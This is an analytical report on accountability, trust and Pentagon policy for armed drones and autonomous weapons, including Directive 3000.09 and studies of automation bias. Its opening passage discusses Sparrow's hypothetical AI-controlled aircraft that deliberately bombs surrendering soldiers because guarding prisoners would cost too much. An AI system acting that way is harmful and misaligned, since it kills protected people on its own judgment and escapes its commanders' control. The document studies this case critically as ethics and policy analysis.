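The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, often nobody can fairly be blamed. He imagined an unmanned aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It bombs them deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction or a mistake about who they are. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who could be charged in the machine's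 place.

Sparrow considered the programmers first. They would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer could be held responsible instead. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow agreed that the same reasoning applied to the weapons of his day, including LOCAAS. But he thought it would fail for a machine that really chose its own targets, because the officer would then be blamed for the machine's decision.

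The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thought that holding it responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. Dismantling a robot that cannot suffer might satisfy the victims' families, but it would not punish anyone. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to fully control them but are not mature enough to take the blame.

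Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. In his view, a just war requires that someone can take responsibility for each death, and a side that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin". He also claimed that autonomous weapons show a disrespect for enemies that accepted weapons do not. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a later reply to his work, argues that this difference is illusory. That objection has some force against his argument about responsibility too, because someone who lays a minefield also doesn't know who will die in it. Sparrow could answer that he condemned anti-personnel mines for the same reason.

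Sparrow's argument cannot explain why the Air Force kept crews on the Predator. Neither the Predator's autopilot nor a missile seeker calculated the burden of taking prisoners. Sparrow also accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He expected this to become unworkable because combat would get too fast for people and enemies would attack the radio links. He also recognized that a person who makes the final decision may still rely on a machine's assessment, as the Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado did.

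*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, found serious obstacles to holding people liable under both criminal and civil law, according to Stop Killer Robots' summary. It also doubted that a successful lawsuit would deter anyone or give victims justice. In the US, the military and its contractors are also immune from many lawsuits. Human Rights Watch (2016) told the Geneva talks that a person who deliberately used a robot to commit a war crime could presumably go to prison, but argued that in most other cases the operators, programmers and manufacturers would all escape liability.

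### A death that nobody ordered

The three main replies are that the commander is answerable, that the state is, or that someone can accept responsibility in advance. The death of Lieutenant Nathan White in 2003 is a good test of them. According to Hawley, the officer in charge only ordered the Patriot launchers made ready, and one then fired automatically. White was an American pilot, so the rules protecting civilians did not apply. But if Hawley is right, the launcher killed him when nobody in the command centre had meant it to fire.

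The 2017 US paper holds people responsible for their decisions to use autonomous weapons, but judges those decisions by the information available at the time. By that standard, the officer was responsible for the order but probably wasn't to blame for the death. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand anyway, which is close to the injustice that Sparrow predicted.

Holding commanders responsible works better if investigators also look at earlier decisions. The people who allowed crews to use the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War had years to think about the risk, whereas the officer in the command centre had seconds. This also answers part of Sparrow's objection, because a commander can be to blame for accepting an unreasonable risk without being to blame for the machine's particular choice. But by this reasoning, nobody is at fault if the risk was reasonable and the weapon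 was well tested.

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons, so a government can owe compensation even if no court could convict an individual. But the 2017 paper also states that mere accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians. If a well-tested weapon malfunctioned over a village, the state that used it might owe the survivors nothing under that law. It could still choose to pay, but a voluntary system is easy to abandon. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that Defense Secretary Hegseth left victims without access to amends when he reversed the Pentagon's work on civilian harm.

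In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. In White's case, this might have been the general who approved the automatic mode. The agreement makes the blame less unfair, and a general who had to sign it would have a strong reason to ask about the tests. Navies already do something similar when they remove a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain was asleep.

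Criminal courts, however, normally convict people for their own fault, and signing would not by itself put the general at fault. The general might lose a career but would probably not go to prison. Human Rights Watch could fairly object that this is a weak response to a massacre, but it is the only one of the three replies that guarantees a named person will be held responsible for an error that nobody foresaw. A refusal by every general to sign would also be useful information about the weapon.

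### Punishment when people made the mistake

The accountability gap is a weaker argument for human control because the military rarely punished people severely for mistaken strikes. The Uruzgan strike ended in reprimands and admonishments, and the Air Force's inspector general found no crime in the Kabul strike. In October 2015 the crew aboard an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

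These few famous cases can't be used to estimate how often people are punished, but they show that a human in the loop does not guarantee a criminal trial. One reason is that the law treats mistakes and intentional killings very differently. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime.

He was writing about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Rona, the attackers did not know that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had stopped using the building years before. Lawyers have proposed several ways to hold individuals liable. Kumar argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026) that the attack may be criminal if it resulted from recklessness. An analysis quoted in *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money,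 2026) argues instead for using Article 92 of American military law, under which a prosecutor would have to prove only that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. In July 2026 members of Congress were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

Article 92 also weakens Human Rights Watch's claim that nearly everyone would escape liability. An American officer who launched an autonomous weapon without reading its test results could be guilty of neglecting a duty, even without intending to harm a civilian. The penalties are much lighter than those for a war crime, and the military would have to bring the case against its own officer. Both problems apply equally to an officer who orders a careless strike by a human crew.

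Human crews leave more for an investigator to examine. The radio record from Uruzgan preserved the crew's doubts about the children, and investigators could ask the crew why they had dismissed them. An autonomous weapon might leave only a score above a threshold. The 2019 US paper suggests automatic logs could help with investigations. They would show what a weapon did and when, but might not show why the software mistook a bus for a launcher.

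Accountability is therefore a good reason to have a named officer approve each strike, as Kreuzer wanted, but not a reason to have anyone land the aircraft by hand. A commander in an operations centre is equally responsible for a missile whether a pilot or an autopilot is steering the Reaper.

### See and avoid

Aviation law did require a pilot, to prevent collisions. Under the "see and avoid" rule, pilots have to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them. Air traffic controllers can't fully take over this job, because gliders, balloons and some light aircraft don't show up reliably on radar.

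A drone has nobody on board to look out of the window. Its pilot may have only a narrow view through a camera, and over a satellite link the picture arrives late. Suppose a drone flying at 100 knots meets a light aircraft coming straight at it at 120 knots:

- closing speed: 100 + 120 = 220 knots, or about 113 metres per second
- distance closed during a two-second delay: 2 × 113 ≈ 226 metres

The pilot's own reaction time would add to that.

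The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, handled the problem by giving the military and other public agencies permission for particular operations. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (2013) set out the conditions that applied for a year from July 2013. Outside airspace set aside for hazardous activities such as military training, they included these:

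- Each drone needed one pilot in command, who was directly responsible for the flight and had to be in a position to take control.
- A pilot could not fly more than one drone at a time.
- The drone had to allow direct intervention by its pilot, except while the link was lost.
- An observer had to watch for other aircraft, either from the ground or from a second aircraft following the drone. The FAA did not normally require this at high altitude, where controllers keep all traffic apart.

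The FAA did not accept cameras on the drone, or the collision warning system that airliners use, as a substitute for the observer. An agency might therefore have to send up a crewed aircraft, with a pilot and a separate observer, to follow the drone. The rules applied whether or not a drone carried weapons, so an unarmed drone photographing a flood needed a pilot in command just as a Reaper did.

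The limit of one drone per pilot conflicted with Colonel Baker's hope that one pilot would supervise a group of small drones. But the FAA did not require anyone to fly by hand. The FAA acknowledged in its notice that most drones were already autonomous to some degree (this report would call many of them automated), and it allowed a drone that had lost its link to land itself. A human on the loop was enough, meaning a pilot who supervised the autopilot and could take over.

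The FAA's rules also don't explain why the Air Force wanted officers at the controls. The notice let the military set its own standards for certifying pilots, and the Army chose enlisted operators. The FAA could relax its conditions if the Pentagon declared a flight a matter of national security.

The FAA had no authority over Afghan or Iraqi airspace, where the Predator and Reaper did most of their fighting. Over international waters, American military aircraft could fly under a separate arrangement called "due regard", which makes the military responsible for avoiding other traffic. The FAA's rules therefore help explain why drones had pilots on training flights and on journeys between American bases, but not why they had pilots over Kandahar. Still, a service that needs pilots at home has less reason to design a system that works without them abroad.

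Sensors gradually began to replace the observers. The Air Force worked on equipment that would let a drone detect and avoid other traffic itself, but MITRE, a research organisation that advises the US government, doubted that using sensors would legally count as seeing. If it didn't, the Air Force would need a rule change or special permission from the FAA. Carey reported in *General Atomics Receives Predator Civil Flight Authorization* that the company later obtained permission to fly a Predator B in North Dakota beyond its operator's sight, using a detection system on the ground. According to Military Aerospace, this system replaced a chase aircraft that cost more and restricted the flights.

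The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allowed a company called Deus X Defense to fly small drones where neither the pilot nor an observer could see them, but it still refers to a "remote pilot in command".

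## Did commanders and soldiers trust unmanned aircraft?

A soldier under fire who could call for either a drone or a fighter jet chose partly on trust, and no law could make him choose the drone. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine, while reliability is how often the machine gets its job right. A pilot trusts an autopilot too little if he switches it off when it lands better than he does, and too much if he reads a book while a faulty one lands the aircraft. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a machine about as much as its record justifies.

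People can rely too much on a machine, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject its good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. Either error can lead a crew to shoot down the wrong aircraft. In 2003, a Patriot crew accepted a false classification and shot down a British Tornado. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

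### The soldiers who call in air strikes

In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed and interviewed between 450 and 500 American service members who work with aircraft from the ground. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes for the ground commander, and others were joint fires observers, who supply targeting information.

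The survey asked them to choose between a manned aircraft and a drone in scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, to troops on the ground, to the mission and to civilians (Schneider and Macdonald, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, 2016). In one scenario, the enemy had surface-to-air missiles. In another, the target was "danger close", so near to friendly troops that the strike might hit them.

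When both the aircrew and the troops were in great danger, 63 per cent of respondents preferred the manned aircraft, according to *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, a critical reply by Askonas and Howard (2018). This is surprising, since one of the main reasons for having drones is to keep pilots out of danger. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, another critical reply, by Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), reports that the preference rose to almost 90 per cent when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high.

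Respondents named favourite aircraft more than 100 times, although the survey did not ask for them. The A-10, a slow jet built to support ground troops, got 48 per cent of these mentions, followed by the AC-130 gunship with 13 per cent. Controllers told Schneider and Macdonald that they wanted a "warm fuzzy" from a pilot who had "skin in the game" because he was flying low enough to be in danger himself. One said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform".

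The armed drones that soldiers rejected also had human pilots, who flew them from Nevada. The survey is therefore little evidence of whether soldiers trusted software. They distrusted the drones partly because the pilots were far away. Some described drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops.

In interviews, Schneider and Macdonald also asked controllers whether they would rather have ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot on board. They chose the one with a pilot on board. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the pilot's distance, because the aircraft is the same, but there was also a practical reason for the choice. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (CNAS, 2018), a reply to the research, Paul Scharre describes the view from a drone as a "soda straw", sharp but very narrow. A pilot in a cockpit can see much more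 of the battlefield, and there was no easy way to send that much data to a ground station, so all ten remote A-10s would have had the narrow view. Scharre thought better drones could solve much of this problem, which Schneider and Macdonald had doubted.

### Familiarity and combat experience

Askonas and Howard thought the controllers simply weren't used to drones. They compared them to a cavalryman in 1913, who might also have chosen one horse over ten horseless carriages. Before about 2010, there were so few armed drones outside special operations that most controllers had never worked with one. Howard himself had directed both manned and unmanned aircraft as a controller in Iraq.

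In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) tested whether controllers with more experience of drones viewed them more favourably. Those who had directed an armed drone in combat were not significantly more favourable than the rest. On average, only 20 per cent of the strikes and other missions that respondents had controlled involved drones. Respondents with a higher share liked drones slightly more, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 31 per cent of the time if experience had no effect. Support for drones was twice as high among those who had more contact than average with drone pilots, a result that would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time if contact had no effect.

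Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But both are in the direction Askonas and Howard predicted, and a doubling would matter if it were real. Face-to-face contact was also rare enough to be worth increasing. On average, controllers had met the crew in person before 12 per cent of missions with manned aircraft and 6 per cent of missions with drones.

Anderson and eight other officers, several of them drone pilots, wrote the reply. One was Michael Byrnes, who had predicted in *Nightfall* that software would beat human fighter pilots. The officers objected that observers are not qualified to direct strikes, and that roughly half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from manned aircraft. They also criticised the sampling, in which respondents suggested further respondents, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

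Their best evidence was how controllers used Reapers after the survey. In the battle against the Islamic State for Sirte, in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were danger close, and some hit within 25 metres of friendly forces. A Hellfire missile has a much smaller warhead than the bombs that fighters usually carry, so it was often the safer weapon in a street battle. Soldiers who asked for strikes that close clearly trusted the crews firing the missiles.

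However, some of the officers' figures are less helpful to them. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the Middle East and Central Asia but launched only 7 per cent of its strikes in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2016:

- strikes per drone sortie, relative to other aircraft, 2015: (7 ÷ 33.3) ÷ (93 ÷ 66.7) ≈ 0.15
- the same for 2016: (9 ÷ 33.3) ÷ (91 ÷ 66.7) ≈ 0.20

This need not mean distrust. The drones' main job was watching, they carried fewer weapons, and they helped with about 81 per cent of all the strikes, often by finding the target. But these figures can't show whether controllers had a preference between drones and manned jets. The strike record shows that controllers were willing to use drones near their own troops, but at least in 2014, many said in the survey that they would rather have had something else.

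Distrust of distant pilots is also a better argument for putting them back in the cockpit than for keeping them in ground stations. It would support keeping remote pilots only if soldiers trusted a drone with no pilot even less, and the survey had no question about that.

### What senior officers wanted from AI

Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, came closer to asking this question. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine randomly varied descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Officers trusted the technology more if it collected intelligence, worked under human supervision and rarely misidentified targets, and much less if it carried out lethal strikes autonomously.

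One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. That sounds strict, but it depends on what the 95 per cent refers to. Take the earlier example of a province with 10 hostile vehicles among 10,000, and suppose the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly:

- hostile vehicles flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- harmless vehicles flagged: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500
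- share of flagged vehicles that are hostile: 9.5 ÷ 509 ≈ 2 per cent

If the officer meant that 95 per cent of the flagged vehicles should be hostile, the standard is far higher. A commander told only that a system is "95 per cent accurate" could easily trust one that meets the lower standard as if it met the higher one.

Lushenko asked nearly 500 officer cadets the same questions a month later. The cadets trusted the technology more than their future commanders did and were more willing to accept misidentified targets, particularly if the system contributed a lot to the mission. Neither group was a representative sample, and the war was hypothetical. Still, the cadets' answers suggest that trust in these weapons could grow as older officers retire, even if the weapons do not improve.

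### Who follows a machine's advice?

Opinions about AI may not predict how people behave when a machine contradicts them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked with Schneider on a project backed by a $1 million Pentagon grant, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*, tested this directly with Lauren Kahn. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, report an experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. It worked like this:

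1. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their shape, and practised five times with immediate feedback.
2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with parts of each one hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.
3. After most answers they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
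4. They could keep their answer or change it.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after getting its advice. The rate was 25 per cent among those with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise to overconfidence, because people who know a little about AI think they understand it but haven't yet learned how it fails. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

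These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance and not automation bias alone. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. All the participants were members of the public making decisions about pictures.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. They estimate that in the easier rounds the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets were better at the task, but the gap remained after adjusting for that. The cadets also calibrated their trust well, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested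 one, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

The same study reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds, which seems much too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, where keeping that answer wouldn't show aversion.

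The cadets' result is encouraging for the Pentagon because it suggests that training can reduce automation bias. It isn't proof, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and people who choose West Point may differ from others before any training. The cadets also took the test without being under fire or having to handle 500 targets in a shift.

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

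In August 2020 DARPA held a contest in which AI programs fought simulated dogfights. The winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five fights to none. The program constantly received its opponent's exact position, information that no real fighter has. It also made head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because the aircraft could collide.

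The contest was part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also set out to measure and increase pilots' trust in this kind of software. Researchers put a pilot in the back seat of a small jet and gave him a second job, managing a wider simulated battle on a screen. A safety pilot in front carried out the software's commands, which made it seem to the pilot behind that the software was flying. Instruments recorded his physical responses and where he was looking. If he kept glancing up from the screen to check on the aircraft, he presumably didn't trust the software.

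How often a pilot looks up to check on the software is a better measure of trust than a questionnaire, because people may say they trust a machine and then watch it nervously. But it only shows how much the pilot trusts the software. To find out whether he trusts it the right amount, researchers would also have to see whether he looked up more often when the software was about to make a mistake. DARPA has publicised the flying far more than any results on trust.

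The software later moved to the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the 2023 practice dogfights. According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to take over during those dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such frequent changes make it harder for pilots to calibrate their trust, because a pilot who has learned how one version behaves may be flying with another a few days later.

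In May 2024 the Air Force's civilian head, Frank Kendall, rode in an F-16 while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour, chasing another jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). Afterwards he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. He could learn a lot from one good flight about how well the software flew, but almost nothing about how often it would choose the wrong target.

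### Working with uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force is now testing drones that accompany fighters and take instructions from their pilots. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot controlled one in flight for the first time in early October 2026. The flight shows that a pilot can direct a drone while flying a fighter, but not how far he would rely on it in combat.

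Kendall, by then out of office, argued that simulations and exercises would be key to building that trust (Stassis, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026). Tucker adds in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Both ideas are sensible, as long as the exercises include failures, because pilots who only ever see the drone succeed will learn to trust it even if it is unreliable.

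Whether pilots rely on a drone may depend more on their workload than on their trust in it. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, told a conference that the mental load was "literally overwhelming" operators. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Cropsey wants to make a complex battle look simple to the person who makes the lethal decisions, much as a phone hides its electronics. A simpler display would help a pilot who can't keep up, but it would also hide some of the evidence that might make him doubt the drone. A pilot with no time to check the drone has to rely on it whether he trusts it or not.

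### When approval becomes a formality

Better software doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. When a machine has been right many times in a row, checking its next answer feels like a waste of time.

The province example shows what this can cost. The original software flagged about 10 hostile vehicles and 100 harmless ones, and an equally accurate, independent reviewer could handle that list in several ways:

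| What the reviewer does | Hostile vehicles approved | Harmless vehicles approved | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every flagged vehicle | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Checks half, approves the rest unseen | 9.9 | 50.4 | 16% |
| Checks one in ten, approves the rest unseen | 9.9 | 90.0 | 10% |
| Checks half, rejects the rest unseen | 4.9 | 0.5 | 91% |

A reviewer who distrusts the software and rejects half of its flags without looking at them lets half of the hostile vehicles go. Commanders would probably notice that and complain. A reviewer who trusts the software too much approves about 50 or 90 harmless vehicles instead of one, but misses no more hostile ones than before. A commander who counted only successful strikes would see nothing wrong, and the records would still show that a human approved every attack.

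Airports have a similar difficulty because their security screeners rarely see a real weapon. Some airports insert false images of guns and knives into the X-ray pictures and record how many the screeners catch. The Air Force could do the same in exercises by adding known harmless vehicles to the software's list and counting how many its reviewers approve.

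## What has Pentagon policy required?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review most weapons that pick their own targets. It has never required a person to fly a drone or approve each shot. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, 17 years after the Predator's first deployment and 11 years after its first missile strike. So it can't explain why the Air Force first put pilots at the controls, though it may have helped keep people deciding when to fire.

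### The plans of 2009 and 2011

In 2009 the Air Force published its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan*, which looked as far ahead as 2047. The plan proposed having one pilot control several aircraft. It also predicted that people would move from being "in" the loop to being "on" it, watching machines carry out certain decisions that people had previously made. It said faster computers would eventually allow a drone to make combat decisions without human input, but political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before a machine could make lethal ones.

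The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* of 2011 stated that, for the foreseeable future, people in all the services would decide when unmanned systems used force and which individual targets they attacked. This is probably the closest the Pentagon has come to a general rule requiring a human in the loop for drone strikes. But a roadmap guides research and spending and does not bind commanders, and this one did not say how long "the foreseeable future" would last. A year later, the Pentagon created a procedure for approving weapons that choose their own targets.

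### Three categories of weapon

The United States first issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who tested how people follow an AI's advice, later worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. The United States reissued it on 25 January 2023.

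The categories depend on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets by itself, and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides which of them to attack.
- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further help from an operator once someone has activated it.
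- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore still autonomous. The classification depends on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target, regardless of how good the software is.

The 2023 version also defines a "specific target group" as something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. Without this definition, an operator could "select" all the T-72s in a province and call the weapon semi-autonomous. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which scatters charges that each search for a vehicle, would count as semi-autonomous if a pilot dropped it on a column of tanks that someone had already found.

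The same missile can fall into different categories depending on how a crew uses it. A homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. A missile fired at a ship whose position is known would meet that test, but one sent to search the sea for any ship would not. The old Tomahawk anti-ship missile is a borderline case. Crews fired it at a particular ship, but the ship had moved by the time the missile arrived, so the missile had to search for it.

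The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, unguided bombs, mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore does not cover Global Hawk or a mine like CAPTOR, even though CAPTOR released its torpedo at a submarine without anyone's approval.

### Classifying three weapons

To find out what the directive requires for a particular weapon, an official can work through four questions:

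1. Does the directive cover the weapon?
2. Once activated, can the weapon engage a target that no operator has selected?
3. If so, is it one of the exempt kinds?
4. If it is not exempt, have senior officials already approved it for this use?

When a Reaper crew selects a truck and fires a laser-guided Hellfire missile at it, the directive does not cover the missile, because laser-guided munitions are listed among those guided by hand. The Reaper is an armed, remotely operated aircraft, so the directive does cover any autonomous functions in its weapon system, but none of them selects targets. A missile that steered itself to the truck the crew had chosen would be semi-autonomous and would need only the usual approvals.

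An autopilot could take off, fly the whole route and land the Reaper without changing the strike's category under the directive, as long as the crew selected the truck as the target. The directive therefore gave the Air Force no reason to land its Reapers by hand.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to automatic mode if there are too many incoming missiles to track. In that mode it is autonomous, because it selects and shoots at targets by itself, and also operator-supervised, because a sailor can stop it. It does not need senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or very large attacks, provided that the targets are materiel (equipment, not people).

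Horowitz writes that the Navy has used the Phalanx safely for decades, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. But in 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett fired at decoys launched by the battleship Missouri, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also defending against missiles. So the exemption covers the kind of weapon with the best-documented American accidents. Someone could still argue for it because a ship's crew may have no other way to survive a large attack, and because exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests.

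The third weapon is a loitering munition like the Harpy, which attacks any enemy radar it finds. "Any enemy radar" is a general class, not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. No exemption covers this kind of attack, so senior officials would have to approve the munition twice. A data link that let an operator call off the attack would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need review.

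If the manufacturer redesigns the munition to send back a picture and wait for an operator to choose the target, it becomes semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, as long as it has no mode for attacking by itself. If the manufacturer later adds that mode in a software update, the munition needs both approvals.

### What counts as appropriate judgment?

Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz takes the phrase to mean that a person makes an informed decision before anyone uses force, so that somebody is accountable and the attack complies with the law. A flexible standard is useful because a Phalanx operator with a few seconds to act cannot exercise the same judgment as a Reaper crew with several hours. A rule strict enough for the Reaper would leave the ship that Phalanx protects undefended.

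The disadvantage is that outsiders can rarely show that the Pentagon has broken the rule. If a commander sends a munition to hunt radars for two hours, the directive lets the officials who approve the weapon decide whether the judgment made before launch was enough.

Pentagon policy requires that a weapon finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what they have to do, what the machine will do, and how to switch its functions on and off. The 2023 version of the policy also incorporates the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles of 2020, one of which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

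That last requirement could be difficult for some weapons to meet. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its target where radio links don't work, so nobody can overrule it after launch. He thinks it would satisfy the human-judgment standard, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. That seems right, but it is hard to see how the missile could be deactivated if it turned towards an airliner, unless it could detect its own mistake.

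### Testing and senior approval

Every weapon the directive covers, exempt or not, must go through realistic tests, including some against an enemy who adapts. Engineers must check that later software changes have not weakened the weapon's safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new way of operating, they may have to test that separately. For weapons that use AI, they must also show they can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

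The directive sets no maximum error rate. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and the standard rises with the harm a mistake could do. Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. This is reasonable, since no test programme could run the millions of clean trials needed to rule out very rare errors. But it means the result depends heavily on who judges the tests. DOT&E, the testing office, has a central role in that work. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut about half its staff, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

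Autonomous weapons without an exemption also need senior approval at two stages. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman must approve it again before the military fields it. The officials check the design and test plans at the first stage, and the results of testing and training at the second. Each stage includes a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process if there is an urgent military need.

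The review does not apply to research, prototypes or early experiments. A company could build a drone that hunts tanks by itself and fly it on a test range without approval from any of these officials.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Without a count of applications and refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the process stops bad weapons, discourages good ones or approves nearly everything.

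### What changed in 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that loses its link | Must not pick new targets by itself, unless senior officials approve the design | No separate rule, but a drone designed to do this is autonomous and needs senior review |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed vehicles, ships and bases | Also those defending deployed drones and uncrewed vessels |
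| What exempt defensive weapons may target | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate rule still requires legal reviews |

The rule on lost links was the part of the 2012 version that applied most directly to the Predator and Reaper. A drone that lost contact with its crew could fly home by itself, but it could not keep looking for people to attack. The 2023 version removed the rule, which probably changed little in practice, though it looks like a major concession to autonomy. Senior officials could already approve exceptions in 2012, and under the 2023 version they review drones that would keep looking for people to attack after losing contact.

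The new exemption for weapons that defend drones may matter more. A future Reaper could carry a weapon that automatically shoots at incoming missiles, and the Air Force would not need senior approval under the directive as long as an operator supervised it. But if the satellite link failed, nobody could supervise the weapon, and the exemption would no longer apply.

### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

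Neither version of Directive 3000.09 contains the phrase "human in the loop", though many people, including some senior defence officials, believe the directive requires one. Horowitz wrote in May 2025 that there is no such requirement and that his office left the phrase out on purpose.

A year later, a Defense Department official said almost the opposite. The official told the Washington news site NOTUS that, according to the directive, the military has "always" kept a person in the loop whenever it uses autonomy (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, June 2026).

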